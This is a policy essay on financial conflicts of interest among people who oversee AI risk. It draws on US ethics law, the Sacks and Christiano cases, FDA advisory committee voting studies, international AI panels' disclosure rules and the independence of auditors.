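Section 208 of title 18, a criminal law, bars officials in the executive branch from taking part personally and substantially in a "particular matter" that will have a direct and predictable effect on their finances. The law also covers the finances of an official's spouse, minor children and any organisation the official serves as a director. A particular matter can be a contract with one company or a regulation for a whole industry, but not a policy that affects the economy at large. The president and vice president are exempt.

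Section 208 is harsher than section 455 because an official who violates it can go to prison, but it allows waivers that judges cannot get. The person who appointed the official can grant one, in advance and in writing, after finding that her interest is "not so substantial" that it is likely to affect her work. A separate kind of waiver covers members of advisory committees, such as the experts who advise the drug regulator. An adviser with millions of dollars in an industry may therefore be allowed to write its rules, even though a judge would have to leave a Microsoft case if he owned one share of the company.

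The government also makes it cheaper for officials to sell. If an official sells $5 million in shares that cost her almost nothing, she could owe about $1 million in federal tax at a 20% rate. If she gets a certificate of divestiture from the Office of Government Ethics before selling, she can postpone that tax by moving the proceeds into government bonds or diversified funds within 60 days. AI companies could copy the idea by covering some of the tax for safety staff who sell, which would give them less reason to refuse.

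An official can instead put her assets in a blind trust, where an independent trustee manages them without telling her what he buys. But she knows which shares she put in, so the law continues to treat them as a conflict until the trustee tells her he has sold them. A blind trust therefore works well for a mixed portfolio that the trustee can quickly replace, but does little for a founder whose wealth is almost all in one AI company, especially if the trustee cannot sell the shares for months.

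### David Sacks and the White House waivers

David Sacks, a venture capitalist, became President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in 2025 while remaining a partner at his investment firm, Craft Ventures. He served as a "special government employee", a part-time status limited to 130 days of work in any 12 months, but Section 208 still applied to him.

In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), Senator Elizabeth Warren acknowledges that he and his firm divested more than $200 million in crypto assets, of which at least $85 million was his own. That June, Axios (2025) reported from a White House memo that he was also selling his stakes in leading AI developers and data-centre companies such as xAI and Meta.

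The White House waived the conflict of interest for much of what he still held. The waiver of 5 March 2025, as quoted by The Lever, covered matters "of general applicability concerning the digital asset industry", so he could work on rules for the whole industry rather than on a deal with one company. The White House justified the waiver on the grounds that his remaining private crypto investments came to less than 3.8% of his investment assets. Fortune (2025) reported that two companies, BitGo and Lightning Labs, made up nearly all of those investments.

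A percentage is a defensible measure, because someone with $1 billion will hardly notice a change in 3.8% of it. But 3.8% of $1 billion is $38 million, more than seven times the stake of the safety tester with $5 million in shares. Measured against the typical income in a profession, as Thompson proposes, the holding would look enormous. The public also could not check the percentage, because Sacks's financial disclosure form was confidential.

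David Sacks's AI holdings attracted more criticism. TheWrap's *David Sacks Calls NYT Conflict-of-Interest ‘Hit Piece’ a ‘Willful Misunderstanding’* describes a New York Times investigation that found he had 708 technology investments, including 449 in companies with ties to AI. The Times said his filings did not give the value of his remaining stakes or the dates of his sales. The count alone is a poor measure of the size of the conflict, because 449 small stakes in start-ups could be worth less than one large stake in a chipmaker.

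Kathleen Clark, a government ethics expert at Washington University in St. Louis, called David Sacks's waivers "sham ethics waivers" and compared them to a presidential pardon in advance, according to Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025). She thought they lacked the objective analysis that a waiver is supposed to contain. Sacks replied that he had sold hundreds of millions of dollars of promising investments "at a substantial cost to my net worth" and that the Office of Government Ethics had approved the waivers. His lawyers added that Congress created his type of post to bring in experts from private business.

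Sacks's point about cost deserves some weight, especially because special government employees cannot get the tax relief that comes with a certificate of divestiture. But his losses on the shares he sold don't show whether the shares he kept influenced him. The ethics office's approval is also less reassuring than it sounds, because the waiver described the decision as the White House's own and Trump had fired the office's director a month earlier.

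Recusal was not a realistic alternative, because an AI adviser who stands aside from AI policy has nothing left to do. Divesting completely would have required Sacks to leave Craft, and according to reports that Warren cites, the White House had scaled back the role because he would not leave. The government therefore had to accept Sacks with his conflicts or appoint someone else. Vermeule's reasoning would favour a waiver if nobody else knew as much, but many people understand technology investment, and the White House could have looked for one who was willing to divest.

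A merger can also restore an interest that an official has sold. Sacks agreed to sell his xAI stake, but SpaceX later took over xAI, and Craft's portfolio includes SpaceX, according to *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*, a Wall Street Journal story republished by Hindustan Times. The firm therefore regained an interest in xAI's business without buying anything. A serious divestment rule would require officials to review their holdings after every merger.

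Sacks left the adviser's post in March 2026 because his permitted time had run out, according to The Straits Times' *White House AI czar David Sacks to step down*. Lawmakers had asked in September 2025 whether he was exceeding the 130-day limit (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2025). He became co-chair of the president's council of science and technology advisers and remained influential. In May he persuaded Trump, reportedly in a last-minute call, to drop a planned order that would have subjected AI models to an extended government review. Trump later signed a slimmer version. Some administration officials privately looked into whether Sacks could profit from blocking regulation, so the waivers evidently had not settled the matter even within the government that issued them. The story doesn't include their findings.

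Sacks may simply believe what he argues. In September he told CBS News that fear of AI was "becoming a panic" and that companies were responsible for making their products safe (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist and an opponent of Sacks on AI, told NPR that Sacks's judgment bothered him more than his conflicts of interest. If Bannon is right, complete divestment would not have changed Sacks's advice. It would still have let people debate the advice without first debating his shares.

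### Paul Christiano's two posts

Paul Christiano had a conflict of interest because he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit while he was a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that tests advanced models. The appointment became public on 9 September 2026, when Axios published *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board*. The OpenAI Foundation said in a footnote to its announcement that, in his government role, he would recuse himself from all matters related to OpenAI and from "all model evaluations".

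Christiano has said that he owns no OpenAI equity and owned none when he joined the government, a point the Foundation's announcement left open. Under section 208, however, he must also count the financial interests of any organisation he serves as a director, so the nonprofit's OpenAI shares give him a legal conflict even though he would not personally profit from them. Under section 455, by contrast, a judge who holds office in a charity does not, for that reason alone, have a financial interest in the shares the charity owns.

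His recusal also covers tests of other companies' models. If the government reports a danger in an Anthropic or Google model, customers may move to OpenAI. He would also learn confidential details about rivals from those tests while advising OpenAI's nonprofit. The wide recusal deals with both problems and spares him from deciding case by case whether a test might help OpenAI.

The recusal is a serious loss to the government because it rules out the work Christiano was hired to do. When he joined the centre's predecessor as head of AI safety, his job was to "design and conduct tests of frontier AI models", according to NIST's *Paul Christiano (Fed)*. He can presumably still advise on general research. But a testing standard for every advanced model would affect OpenAI as much as any direct evaluation, and it is unclear from the footnote whether he may work on one.

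This arrangement protects the government's impartiality far better than Sacks's waivers, but makes much less use of the adviser. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much Christiano achieves at OpenAI, where he helps oversee safety. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) said his decision was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of the company's safety practices, and asked the world to judge AI developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify. The government centre is one of the few outsiders able to verify them, and it now has to do so without his help.

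### A head of safety who can never decide

Suppose an AI company bars anyone with a financial interest in a release from helping to decide on it. Its head of safety has $20 million in shares, so she must recuse herself from all ten releases the company considers each year. Her deputy, who owns $2 million in shares, and the chief executive must do the same. The most senior person free to decide is a junior tester paid only in cash, two levels below the head of safety.

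The rule takes away the head of safety's responsibility for the decision but leaves her with most of her power over it. She chose the tests, hired the people who ran them and set the threshold for calling a model dangerous. She also decides whether the junior tester is promoted, and the tester knows it. If the model later causes an accident, she can truthfully say that she never approved it.

The company might appeal to necessity and let her decide after all, since nobody else there has her experience. But in *Will*, every federal judge had an unavoidable interest in federal judges' pay. This company's senior staff all hold shares because it pays them in shares, and it could change that with its next appointment.

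A company could let an employee who owns its shares present the evidence to directors who own none, answer their questions and leave before they vote. The directors could then use her knowledge and allow for her stake, although they may not know enough to notice what she left out. For someone whose whole job is to judge releases, selling the shares is better.

A judge can sometimes sell a conflicting investment in the middle of a case, but a head of safety should sell her stake in the company before she sees her first test results. If she sells after a test reveals a serious danger, she avoids the loss that made her conflicted and passes it to a buyer who doesn't know about the test. In a listed company, that would probably be insider trading.

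## Independent advisory panels

An organisation whose senior people all own shares can put a question to an advisory panel, a group of outsiders whose answer it is free to ignore. Panel members usually weigh evidence that others have gathered and say what they think it shows. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is not an advisory panel in this sense, because it can stop a release. An auditor is not one either, because an auditor checks a particular claim that a company has made.

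Officials sometimes ignore a panel's advice. In November 2020 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) consulted a committee about aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease. No member agreed that the agency could reasonably treat the drug's most favourable trial as the main evidence that it worked. The FDA approved the drug the following June, and three members resigned. But the committee had voted in public, so everyone could see that the agency had gone against it, and Congress investigated. A company that asks for advice in private doesn't face that pressure.

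### How the FDA screens its advisers

The FDA's advisory committees consist mostly of outside doctors and scientists, and the agency consults them about only some drugs. In 2001, it consulted them before 21% of its new drug approvals, according to *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (Lurie et al., 2006).

Before each meeting, a member lists her investments, jobs, patents and research grants on a form, along with any consulting or paid speaking in the past year. Under the rules of that period, the agency excluded anyone who had more than $100,000, or more than 15% of her net worth, in a company that the outcome was likely to affect. The dollar limit applied even if the holding was a small part of her fortune. The White House used that reason to excuse David Sacks's holdings. Below those limits, officials could grant a waiver if, among other things, the agency's need for her outweighed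 the conflict, according to *Improving the use of research evidence in guideline development* (2006).

Congress tightened the conflict-of-interest rules for FDA advisory committees in 2007. It allowed waivers only where a member's expertise was essential to the committee, and it lowered the permitted rate of waivers each year, to three quarters of the 2007 level by 2012. The FDA also set a general ceiling of $50,000 on an adviser's combined holdings in the affected companies. In 2012 Congress removed the yearly limits on waivers, after complaints that the rules made seats hard to fill.

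### How members with conflicts voted

Lurie and his co-authors worked for Public Citizen, a consumer group that had threatened to sue the FDA over disclosure. They read transcripts of 221 meetings that the agency's drug committees held between 2001 and 2004. At 73% of the meetings, at least one adviser declared a conflict. At 22%, more than half of the committee's regular members had one. The FDA recused members only about 1% of the time.

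Lurie and colleagues recalculated the yes-or-no votes on particular drugs at 76 meetings, leaving out advisers who had conflicts. The result became less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings, more favourable at 8 and no different at 4. The other meetings had no conflicts to remove. The majority never changed sides. Supporters of the FDA took this as proof that its conflict rules were working, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Conflicts on FDA Panels Detailed*.

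The outcome was different at a meeting in 2005, just after the study period, when a committee considered whether three painkillers were too dangerous to stay on the market. Advisers who had taken consulting fees from the makers cast 93% of their votes in favour of the drugs, compared with 56% for the other advisers. Without the paid consultants' votes, the committee would have recommended withdrawing two of the three drugs. Conflicts of interest can therefore change the result of an important vote, even though they rarely change results.

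The researchers also compared members at the same meeting. Where the vote was split, an adviser with any financial tie was 1.1 times as likely to support the drug as one with none. If 60% of the advisers without ties supported a drug, about 66% of those with ties would. This 10% increase applies to one member's vote, although Lurie and his co-authors describe it as a higher chance that the meeting would favour the drug. A few extra votes seldom change the outcome, which is why the recount found no reversals.

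An adviser paid by a rival company has a reason to vote against the drug under review, yet the study found that such advisers were 1.2 times as likely to vote for it. They cast 36 votes in favour, compared with about 29.5 in a simulation that assumed ties made no difference. Only 11 meetings were usable for studying ties to the drug's own maker, too few to show whether members leaned either way. The study suggests that a tie to any drug company may indicate a friendly attitude to the industry in general. If that is right, an adviser who sells her shares will keep voting as she did before, and the third premise, that removing the stake removes the bias, is false for her.

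### One company or several

Pham-Kanter (2014), in *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees*, examined 15,739 votes by 1,379 committee members at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. She separated members who had ties only to the sponsor, the company whose drug was under review, from members who also had ties to its competitors. RAPS, a professional society for people who work in regulation, quotes her finding of "a pro-sponsor voting bias" in the first group but not the second.

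Members with ties only to the sponsor had about 1.5 times the odds of voting in its favor as members with no ties. Members who served on an advisory board only for the sponsor had about five times the odds of members with no ties. If members with no ties split evenly, roughly 60% of those with ties only to the sponsor would vote for the drug, as would 83% of those on the sponsor's advisory board alone.

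ERG, a consultancy that the FDA hired, extended Lurie's analysis to 2008 and found no statistically significant link between panel members' ties to a sponsor and their votes for its product. Putting all members with ties in one group may have hidden a link, because it mixes members who lean towards the sponsor with members who don't.

The difference has at least two possible explanations. A doctor who advises five makers of diabetes drugs loses little if one stops hiring her, while a doctor who advises only one may lose all her consulting income. The doctors whom every company wants to hire may also be the most eminent, and eminent people may be harder to sway.

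Spreading investments across many AI companies does not remove a panel member's conflict of interest in judging AI risk. Suppose a member has $1 million in each of five companies. If the panel finds that one company's model is dangerous and its shares fall by 30%, she loses $300,000, but customers may move to the other four companies, and if their shares rise by 5%, she gets $200,000 back. If the panel instead finds that every model of that kind is too dangerous to release, all five holdings may fall by 30%, in which case she loses $1.5 million. Drug committees nearly always judge one company's product, but AI panels often consider dangers that the whole industry shares, and a spread of holdings gives no protection in those cases.

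### What a voting record leaves out

These researchers could not tell which votes were wrong. A member with shares who votes for a good drug has made the right decision, whatever her reasons. The financial ties were also not randomly assigned. A company may hire a doctor because she already admires its drug, in which case her opinion led to the payment.

The recount also assumes that the other members would have voted the same way if those with conflicts had been absent. Suppose a committee supports a drug by nine votes to four, and three of the nine have conflicts. Without those three votes, the drug still wins by six to four. But if the three had persuaded two of the other six during the meeting, the drug would have lost by six to four in their absence. Lurie and his co-authors looked for such an effect by checking whether committees with more conflicts were more favourable to drugs. They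 found no relationship, which is some reassurance, but they could easily have missed an influence on a few close votes.

A vote also cannot show whether a member who supported a drug had persuaded herself that it was safe or was protecting a client. Finally, the FDA had already excluded some of the people with the largest stakes. The studies measure only the conflicts that remained, so they probably underestimate the effect that conflicts would have without screening.

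### Do the best-informed people have ties?

Muraglitazar, a diabetes drug that came before a committee in September 2005, is the strongest example for those who think that excluding experts with conflicts of interest does harm. The meeting needed a cardiologist because it had to consider whether the drug damaged the heart, but none took part, partly because the committee's only one had a conflict. The members recommended approval. Weeks later, outside cardiologists reanalysed the trial data and reported that patients on the drug had more heart attacks, strokes and deaths. The makers eventually abandoned it. Nobody can know whether a cardiologist at the meeting would have noticed the problem.

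In 2007 the consultants who later extended Lurie's study scored FDA advisers on their publications and other signs of expertise. Advisers who needed conflict-of-interest waivers tended to score higher, as one would expect if companies hire the best-known people. This doesn't show that advisers with slightly shorter publication lists give worse advice.

The shortage of experts without ties differs greatly between fields. Lurie and colleagues found conflicts in 51% of appearances by advisers on the FDA's anaesthetics committee but in only 10% on its reproductive health committee, whose advisers were presumably no less expert in their field. Seven of the 16 committees kept the rate at or below 20%. Lurie told reporters that the FDA could find qualified people without ties, according to MM+M's *JAMA study concludes FDA panel members often have financial*. Opponents of the 2012 change added that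 the agency hadn't been using all the waivers Congress allowed. If so, the limits on waivers can hardly have kept the seats empty.

An expert with a conflict of interest can inform a panel without voting, though both sides sometimes argue as if the expert must either vote or stay away. The FDA recused one adviser from a meeting because he had invented a competing product. He attended as a member of the public, disclosed his interest and gave a presentation. A panel could invite a conflicted cardiologist to do the same, with a small risk that members would defer to her.

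That risk grows if the organisers screen only the people who vote. In Lurie's sample, at least 37% of the speakers from the public had a financial conflict, a higher rate than among the advisers, and drug companies had flown some of these speakers to the meeting. The patient groups that testified often took money from an affected company. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026) write in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* that the FDA has still done less about drug companies' funding of these representatives' organisations than about its scientists' conflicts.

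An AI panel is likely to have trouble finding experts without financial conflicts, because few people have trained the largest models and most of those who have did it at a company that paid them in shares. If the panel excluded all of them, it would lose a lot of knowledge about how such models fail. It would lose much less by excluding only those who still hold the shares, because former employees can sell theirs.

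### The dismissal of the vaccine committee

In April 2025 the FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, announced that the agency would exclude employees of drug companies and other regulated firms from membership of its advisory committees wherever the law allowed. Most of the people affected were industry representatives, who had no vote, so the change affected appearances more than outcomes. The agency also began holding discussions outside the committee system with "expert panels" of its own choosing, on subjects such as hormone treatment for menopause. Critics complained that these panels did not go through the usual public checks for conflicts.

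On 9 June, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, made a much larger change by dismissing all 17 members of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, which advises the government on who should get which vaccines. In a Wall Street Journal article, he accused the committee of persistent conflicts of interest and called it a rubber stamp for vaccines.

Congressional investigators reported in 2000 that four of the eight federal advisory committee members who had voted for guidelines on a rotavirus vaccine had ties to companies developing similar vaccines. The manufacturer had withdrawn the vaccine in 1999 because it caused a dangerous bowel obstruction in some infants. In 2009 a federal inspector found that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had failed to deal with potential conflicts of interest among most of its outside advisers.

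By 2025, however, conflicts on the committee were rare. That August, Genevieve Kanter (who had published the 2014 voting study as Pham-Kanter) and colleagues reported in JAMA that 43% of members had declared a conflict in 2000, compared with 5% in 2024. Shares, royalties and consulting fees from vaccine makers had almost disappeared. The figures depend on what members chose to declare, but Kennedy did not produce evidence of widespread hidden interests.

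At a rate of 5%, a rule against conflicts would have removed about one of the committee's 17 members. Kennedy removed all 17, so conflicts of interest cannot have been the whole reason. Two of the people he then appointed, Robert Malone and Martin Kulldorff, also had a financial interest, but in the opposite direction, because they had been paid expert witnesses in lawsuits against the vaccine maker Merck. The new members went through a financial review, and one appointee withdrew during it. In December 2025 the new committee voted to stop recommending that every baby get a dose of hepatitis B vaccine at birth.

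Kennedy's defenders can reply that the committee's real problem was a shared outlook. People who spend their careers on vaccines mostly believe in them, and financial disclosure forms will not reveal that. They can also argue that an elected government is entitled to choose its advisers. Both points are reasonable, but neither concerns conflicts of interest as Bero and Grundy define them, because people cannot divest a conviction. An official who wants advisers with different convictions can say so and defend the choice. If he cites conflicts of interest instead, he wrongly accuses most of the departing members, and the public may be slower to believe the next report of a real conflict.

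Nearly every AI researcher has taken money from a technology company, a government or a foundation with views on AI risk, so a minister who dislikes an AI panel's conclusions could cite a financial tie as grounds for replacing its members. A written limit on holdings makes this harder if it applies equally to the replacements and someone other than the minister decides who has exceeded it.

When the UN General Assembly appointed its scientific panel on AI in February 2026, Ukraine's representative objected that the Russian nominee had a potential conflict of interest because he managed a leading state-owned bank, according to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists the nominee, Andrei Neznamov, as a managing director for AI at Sberbank, which develops AI models. His job creates a conflict of interest by any ordinary definition.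 But Ukraine is at war with Russia, and several members from other countries also work for companies that build AI.

### What three AI panels forbid

Three international bodies now give governments outside advice on the dangers of AI, and none bars members from owning shares in AI companies.

The European Union's 60-seat scientific panel has the strictest independence rules. The panel helps to enforce the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, and can formally alert officials that a model may pose a risk to society at large. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) bars members from being employed by any company that provides AI systems, or from having a contract with one that could affect their independence. These two bans do not cover someone who only owns shares in an AI company.

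The European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) required applicants to declare, on an attached form, any holding worth more than €10,000 in one company or carrying at least 5% of its votes. They also had to list jobs, consulting and research funding from the past five years, as well as patents and the relevant interests of their spouses, parents and children. If officials decide that an interest amounts to a conflict, they can reject the applicant, or appoint them but exclude them from certain discussions and votes. The Commission publishes the declarations of everyone it appoints.

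The €10,000 limit applies to each company separately. An expert with €9,000 in each of ten AI companies has €90,000 at stake and can truthfully answer no to the question about investments. A later question covers anything else that might undermine her independence, but she has to decide for herself whether her shares count, and people are poor judges of their own bias.

The UN's panel has 40 members. A United Nations (2025) draft from June only encouraged candidates to disclose their conflicts of interest. By August, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) required candidates to disclose all financial, professional and personal interests that may affect their impartiality, and required members to keep doing so. The resolution bans UN employees from the panel but not employees of AI companies, and it doesn't require anyone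 to publish the disclosures.

Oweke points out in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that four of the 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology companies (Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce). The EU's rule would exclude all four. Oweke, who represented developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, adds that governments could not agree on detailed operating rules and left the panel to write its own. Its members therefore had to decide when to recuse one another.

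The UN's scientific panel on AI published a preliminary report in July 2026 without any declarations of its members' interests, according to Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*. They say this is not evidence that industry has captured the panel, but they want the panel to publish full declarations and set up a standing committee with rules for recusal. They note that the European drug regulator puts its experts' declarations in a searchable database, while the UN's climate panel keeps them confidential but has a committee review them. The AI panel's funders include the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund. Omidyar Network had announced in 2024 that it owned shares in Anthropic, so a panel can have an indirect connection to an AI company even if none of its members has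 one.

The *International AI Safety Report*, which the British government commissioned after a summit in 2023, has the loosest rules. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) lists transparency about contributors' interests among its principles, but it does not specify a disclosure form, a minimum holding that must be disclosed, or a ban on any financial interests. The chair, computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, makes the final decision on the content.

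The second edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), names each writer's employer or describes the writer as independent. The writers listed come from universities, research institutes and nonprofit groups, not from the large AI developers. But listing employers does not disclose shareholdings, so a former employee of an AI company who now teaches at a university could hold millions of dollars in the company's stock and still appear under the university's name. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI reviewed a draft, and the writing team decided which of their comments to accept. The companies' role was similar to that of the recused inventor at the FDA, who could speak but not vote.

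| Panel | What it forbids | What members must declare | Are declarations public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU scientific panel | Jobs at AI providers, and contracts with them that could affect independence | Holdings above €10,000 or with 5% of votes; past jobs and funding; patents; family interests | Yes |
| UN scientific panel | Jobs in the UN system | All conflicts of interest | No duty to publish |
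| International AI Safety Report | No job or holding | Interests, in no fixed form | Reports should be open about interests; the 2026 edition lists affiliations |

A ban on shares in AI developers would probably exclude few experts from the EU's panel of 60 or the UN's panel of 40, because academics are seldom paid in such shares and members who own some could sell them. A ban on industry jobs would exclude more, but the EU has such a ban and had still recruited all 60 experts by June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. The EU also keeps a reserve list of qualified applicants, so excluding someone need not leave a gap in the panel's expertise.

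### What outsiders can learn about a model

The fourth premise is that the remaining judges know enough, which filling the panel does not guarantee. Judging AI risk requires access to evidence as well as expertise, and the best evidence about a new model is usually inside the company that built it, in test results its own staff produced.

Suppose those tests reveal ten warning signs, and employees who own shares leave four out of the summary they send to a panel. Even if the panel's members own no shares and have excellent judgment, they will base their conclusion on the other six. The UN panel has a milder version of this problem. Tucker and colleagues note that its preliminary report warns about developers assessing their own systems but relies heavily on evidence from developers and people close to them.

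FDA advisers are better placed because drug companies must by law submit their trial data, and the agency's scientists analyse it before a meeting. Cardiologists were able to spot the danger of muraglitazar within weeks because the FDA had made the trial results public.

The EU's panel has limited power to seek information from companies. A member leading one of its tasks can propose that the Commission demand information from a company if at least a third of the panel's 60 members, or 20 people, support the proposal. The EU's AI Office then decides whether the request is necessary and proportionate, taking trade secrets into account, and it can refuse to share what it receives if it sees a security risk. A formal alert about a model requires a majority of the panel, or 31 votes. These requirements protect companies from careless accusations, but they also make it harder for experts who suspect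 a danger to get the company data they need to check.

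## Independent auditors and evaluators

Unlike an advisory panel, an auditor goes into the company and checks its claims against its records, such as a claim that staff followed its safety rules before a release. An evaluator tests the AI model itself. A company can pass an honest audit and still release a dangerous model if its safety rules are weak.

Auditors and evaluators can have a conflict of interest even if they own no shares in the company they check, because that company usually chooses them, pays them and can replace them. Suppose an evaluation firm earns $5 million a year from an AI company and expects the work to continue for four more years. If a harsh report has a 40% chance of losing the client, the firm's expected loss is $8 million. That is more than five times what a warning would cost the safety tester with $5 million in shares.

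### Arthur Andersen and Enron

The accountant Arthur Andersen built his Chicago firm's reputation partly on refusing to please clients. He once refused a client's demand, saying he wouldn't do it for all the money in the city (Moore and Loewenstein, 2004).

In 2000, the auditing firm Arthur Andersen earned $52 million from the energy company Enron, about $25 million of it for auditing Enron's accounts and the rest for consulting and other work. The law barred the auditors from owning Enron shares, but they still approved accounts that hid large debts, partly through partnerships run by Enron's finance chief. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. In June 2002, a jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice because its staff had shredded Enron documents. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then the firm had lost its clients and nearly all its staff.

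Enron brought in well under 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so the firm could have afforded to lose it. But Enron was the lead audit partner's main client, and his standing in the firm depended on the account. A rule based only on the share of a firm's income that comes from one client would miss this conflict.

Audits by firms other than Andersen also failed. Moore and Loewenstein report that American companies together corrected their published earnings about 28 times a year between 1977 and 1997, and about 160 times a year over the next five years. Stricter regulators may explain some of that increase, since companies have little reason to correct their accounts if nobody questions them.

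### How honest auditors drift

In *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (2002), Max Bazerman, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, who study how people make judgments, argued that audit failures come mainly from unconscious bias rather than corruption. An auditor often has to decide whether an estimate is reasonable, such as how much of a customer's debt will ever be paid, which leaves room for bias. She knows the client's staff and may like them. If she objects, she risks losing the client immediately, whereas the investors she would protect are strangers who may lose money years later.

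An auditor also reviews figures that someone else prepared, and people will often accept a generous estimate they would not have made themselves. Suppose a company claims a profit of $100 million and the auditor privately thinks $97 million is nearer the truth. The difference is small, so she approves the company's figure. The gap grows to $6 million the next year and $10 million the year after. To object now, she would have to admit that she should have objected earlier. Bazerman and his co-authors thought this could lead an honest auditor to knowingly hide a problem that began as an innocent mistake.

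An AI evaluator could drift in the same way. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task in two of ten attempts and she accepts the company's explanation that this was luck, she will find it awkward to raise the alarm when the next model succeeds in three.

Auditors have conflicts of interest largely because of who employs them. They nominally work for shareholders and the public, but *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, points out that the organisations they audit hire, pay and can fire them. In their testimony *The Challenge of Auditor Independence*, Bazerman and Loewenstein told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that the only solution was to eliminate the conflicts, and dismissed better training and tougher penalties. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, found signs that people in laboratory tests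 believed their own biased judgments.

An audit firm's need to protect its reputation, often cited as a safeguard against conflicts of interest, does not always keep it honest. Nobody pays for the signature of a firm known for approving false accounts, yet the prospect of losing its business did not stop Andersen, which collapsed after the Enron scandal. Reputation also protects the public only if people later find out that the audit was wrong. Enron's bankruptcy exposed its accounts within a few years, but a terrorist who gets help from an AI model may leave no evidence of which model he used or who had cleared it.

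### What Congress changed in 2002

Congress responded to Enron and other scandals with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which became law in July 2002. It changed the relationship between listed companies and their auditors in several ways:

- An auditor may not sell a client most other services, such as bookkeeping, designing its financial software or valuing its assets. Tax advice remains legal if the client's directors approve it.
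- The partner who leads an audit must leave that client after five years, although the firm can stay.
- A committee of independent directors, instead of the chief executive, hires, pays and supervises the auditor. Its members may not take consulting fees from the company.
- If someone from the audit team becomes the client's chief executive or finance chief, the firm cannot audit that client for a year.
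- A new public board inspects audit firms and can punish them.

The company still pays its auditor, and the same firm may audit it for decades. According to a summary by Martin, an accounting professor, Bazerman and his co-authors therefore expected the Act to leave the bias in place. They doubted that investors could make good use of disclosures about auditors' conflicts, and thought stricter accounting standards would not help much because slight ambiguity is enough to bias people. They preferred firms that only audit, on fixed contracts that the client cannot end early.

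Letting a board committee choose the auditor makes more sense for financial accounts than for AI risk. Committee members represent shareholders and may own shares themselves. Shareholders are the main victims of false accounts, so the committee has a good reason to want an auditor who will detect them. Most of the people a dangerous AI model would injure are not shareholders, and a committee whose members own shares may lose money if its evaluator finds a danger. This gives the committee a reason to prefer an evaluator who won't find one.

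### Do fees for other work make audits worse?

The ban on other services assumes that an auditor who earns consulting fees from a client will be more lenient. Two studies from 2002 reached opposite conclusions about this.

Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002), in *The Relation between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management*, examined about 3,000 companies in the first year that American firms had to publish what they paid their auditors. Companies that paid a larger share of those fees for non-audit services made larger accounting adjustments that depended on managers' judgment. They were also more likely to match or just beat analysts' profit forecasts, which suggests that someone had adjusted the figures to reach them.

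An auditor who doubts that a company will survive the next year must say so in her report, even though this can frighten off lenders and lose her the client. *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam, 2002) examined more than 1,000 companies in financial trouble and found that auditors with higher fees for other services were no less likely to give this warning. The study suggests that fear of lawsuits and a damaged reputation outweighs the fees.

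Both results could be right. Accounting adjustments are open to interpretation and seldom lead to lawsuits, but an auditor who fails to warn about a company that then goes bankrupt is an obvious target for one. Kunda's account of motivated reasoning would predict more bias where the evidence is more ambiguous. The evidence of harm is also weaker than it first looked, because *Do Nonaudit Services Compromise Auditor Independence?* (Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew, 2003) reported that the link with adjustments largely disappeared after controlling for company performance.

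Neither of the 2002 studies could test the main source of the conflict, because every auditor in them depended on the client for the audit fee. They could only compare auditors who earned a lot of extra money from a client with auditors who earned a little. Someone had to change the system to find out what happens when the client no longer chooses and pays the auditor.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

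The Indian state of Gujarat requires many industrial plants to commission a yearly pollution audit. A private auditor visits the plant, measures what comes out of its chimneys and pipes, and sends the results to the state regulator. The plant normally chooses and pays the auditor.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment, run with the regulator, on 473 plants. The experiment placed 233 randomly chosen plants under new rules and left the other 240 under the ordinary system. The regulator assigned an auditor to each of the 233 plants by lottery. A central pool paid these auditors a fixed fee, so the plants could not reward or punish them. Soon after the auditors' visits, engineers repeated the measurements at a random sample of the plants. In the second year, the pool also paid auditors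 more if their readings matched the repeated ones.

Under the ordinary system, auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit, whatever the plant was emitting. They reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for soot and dust from chimneys, but independent measurements showed that 59% did.

Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully at the plants with the new rules, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest people.

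The plants also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations. If emissions follow a bell curve, that would move a plant from the middle of the range to a point where about 58% of plants pollute more than it does. The heaviest polluters made most of the cuts, probably because they had the most to fear from a regulator who had accurate reports. This matters for the fifth premise, that the people in charge act on the judgment, because accurate reports would have changed much less if the regulator had been unable to punish anyone.

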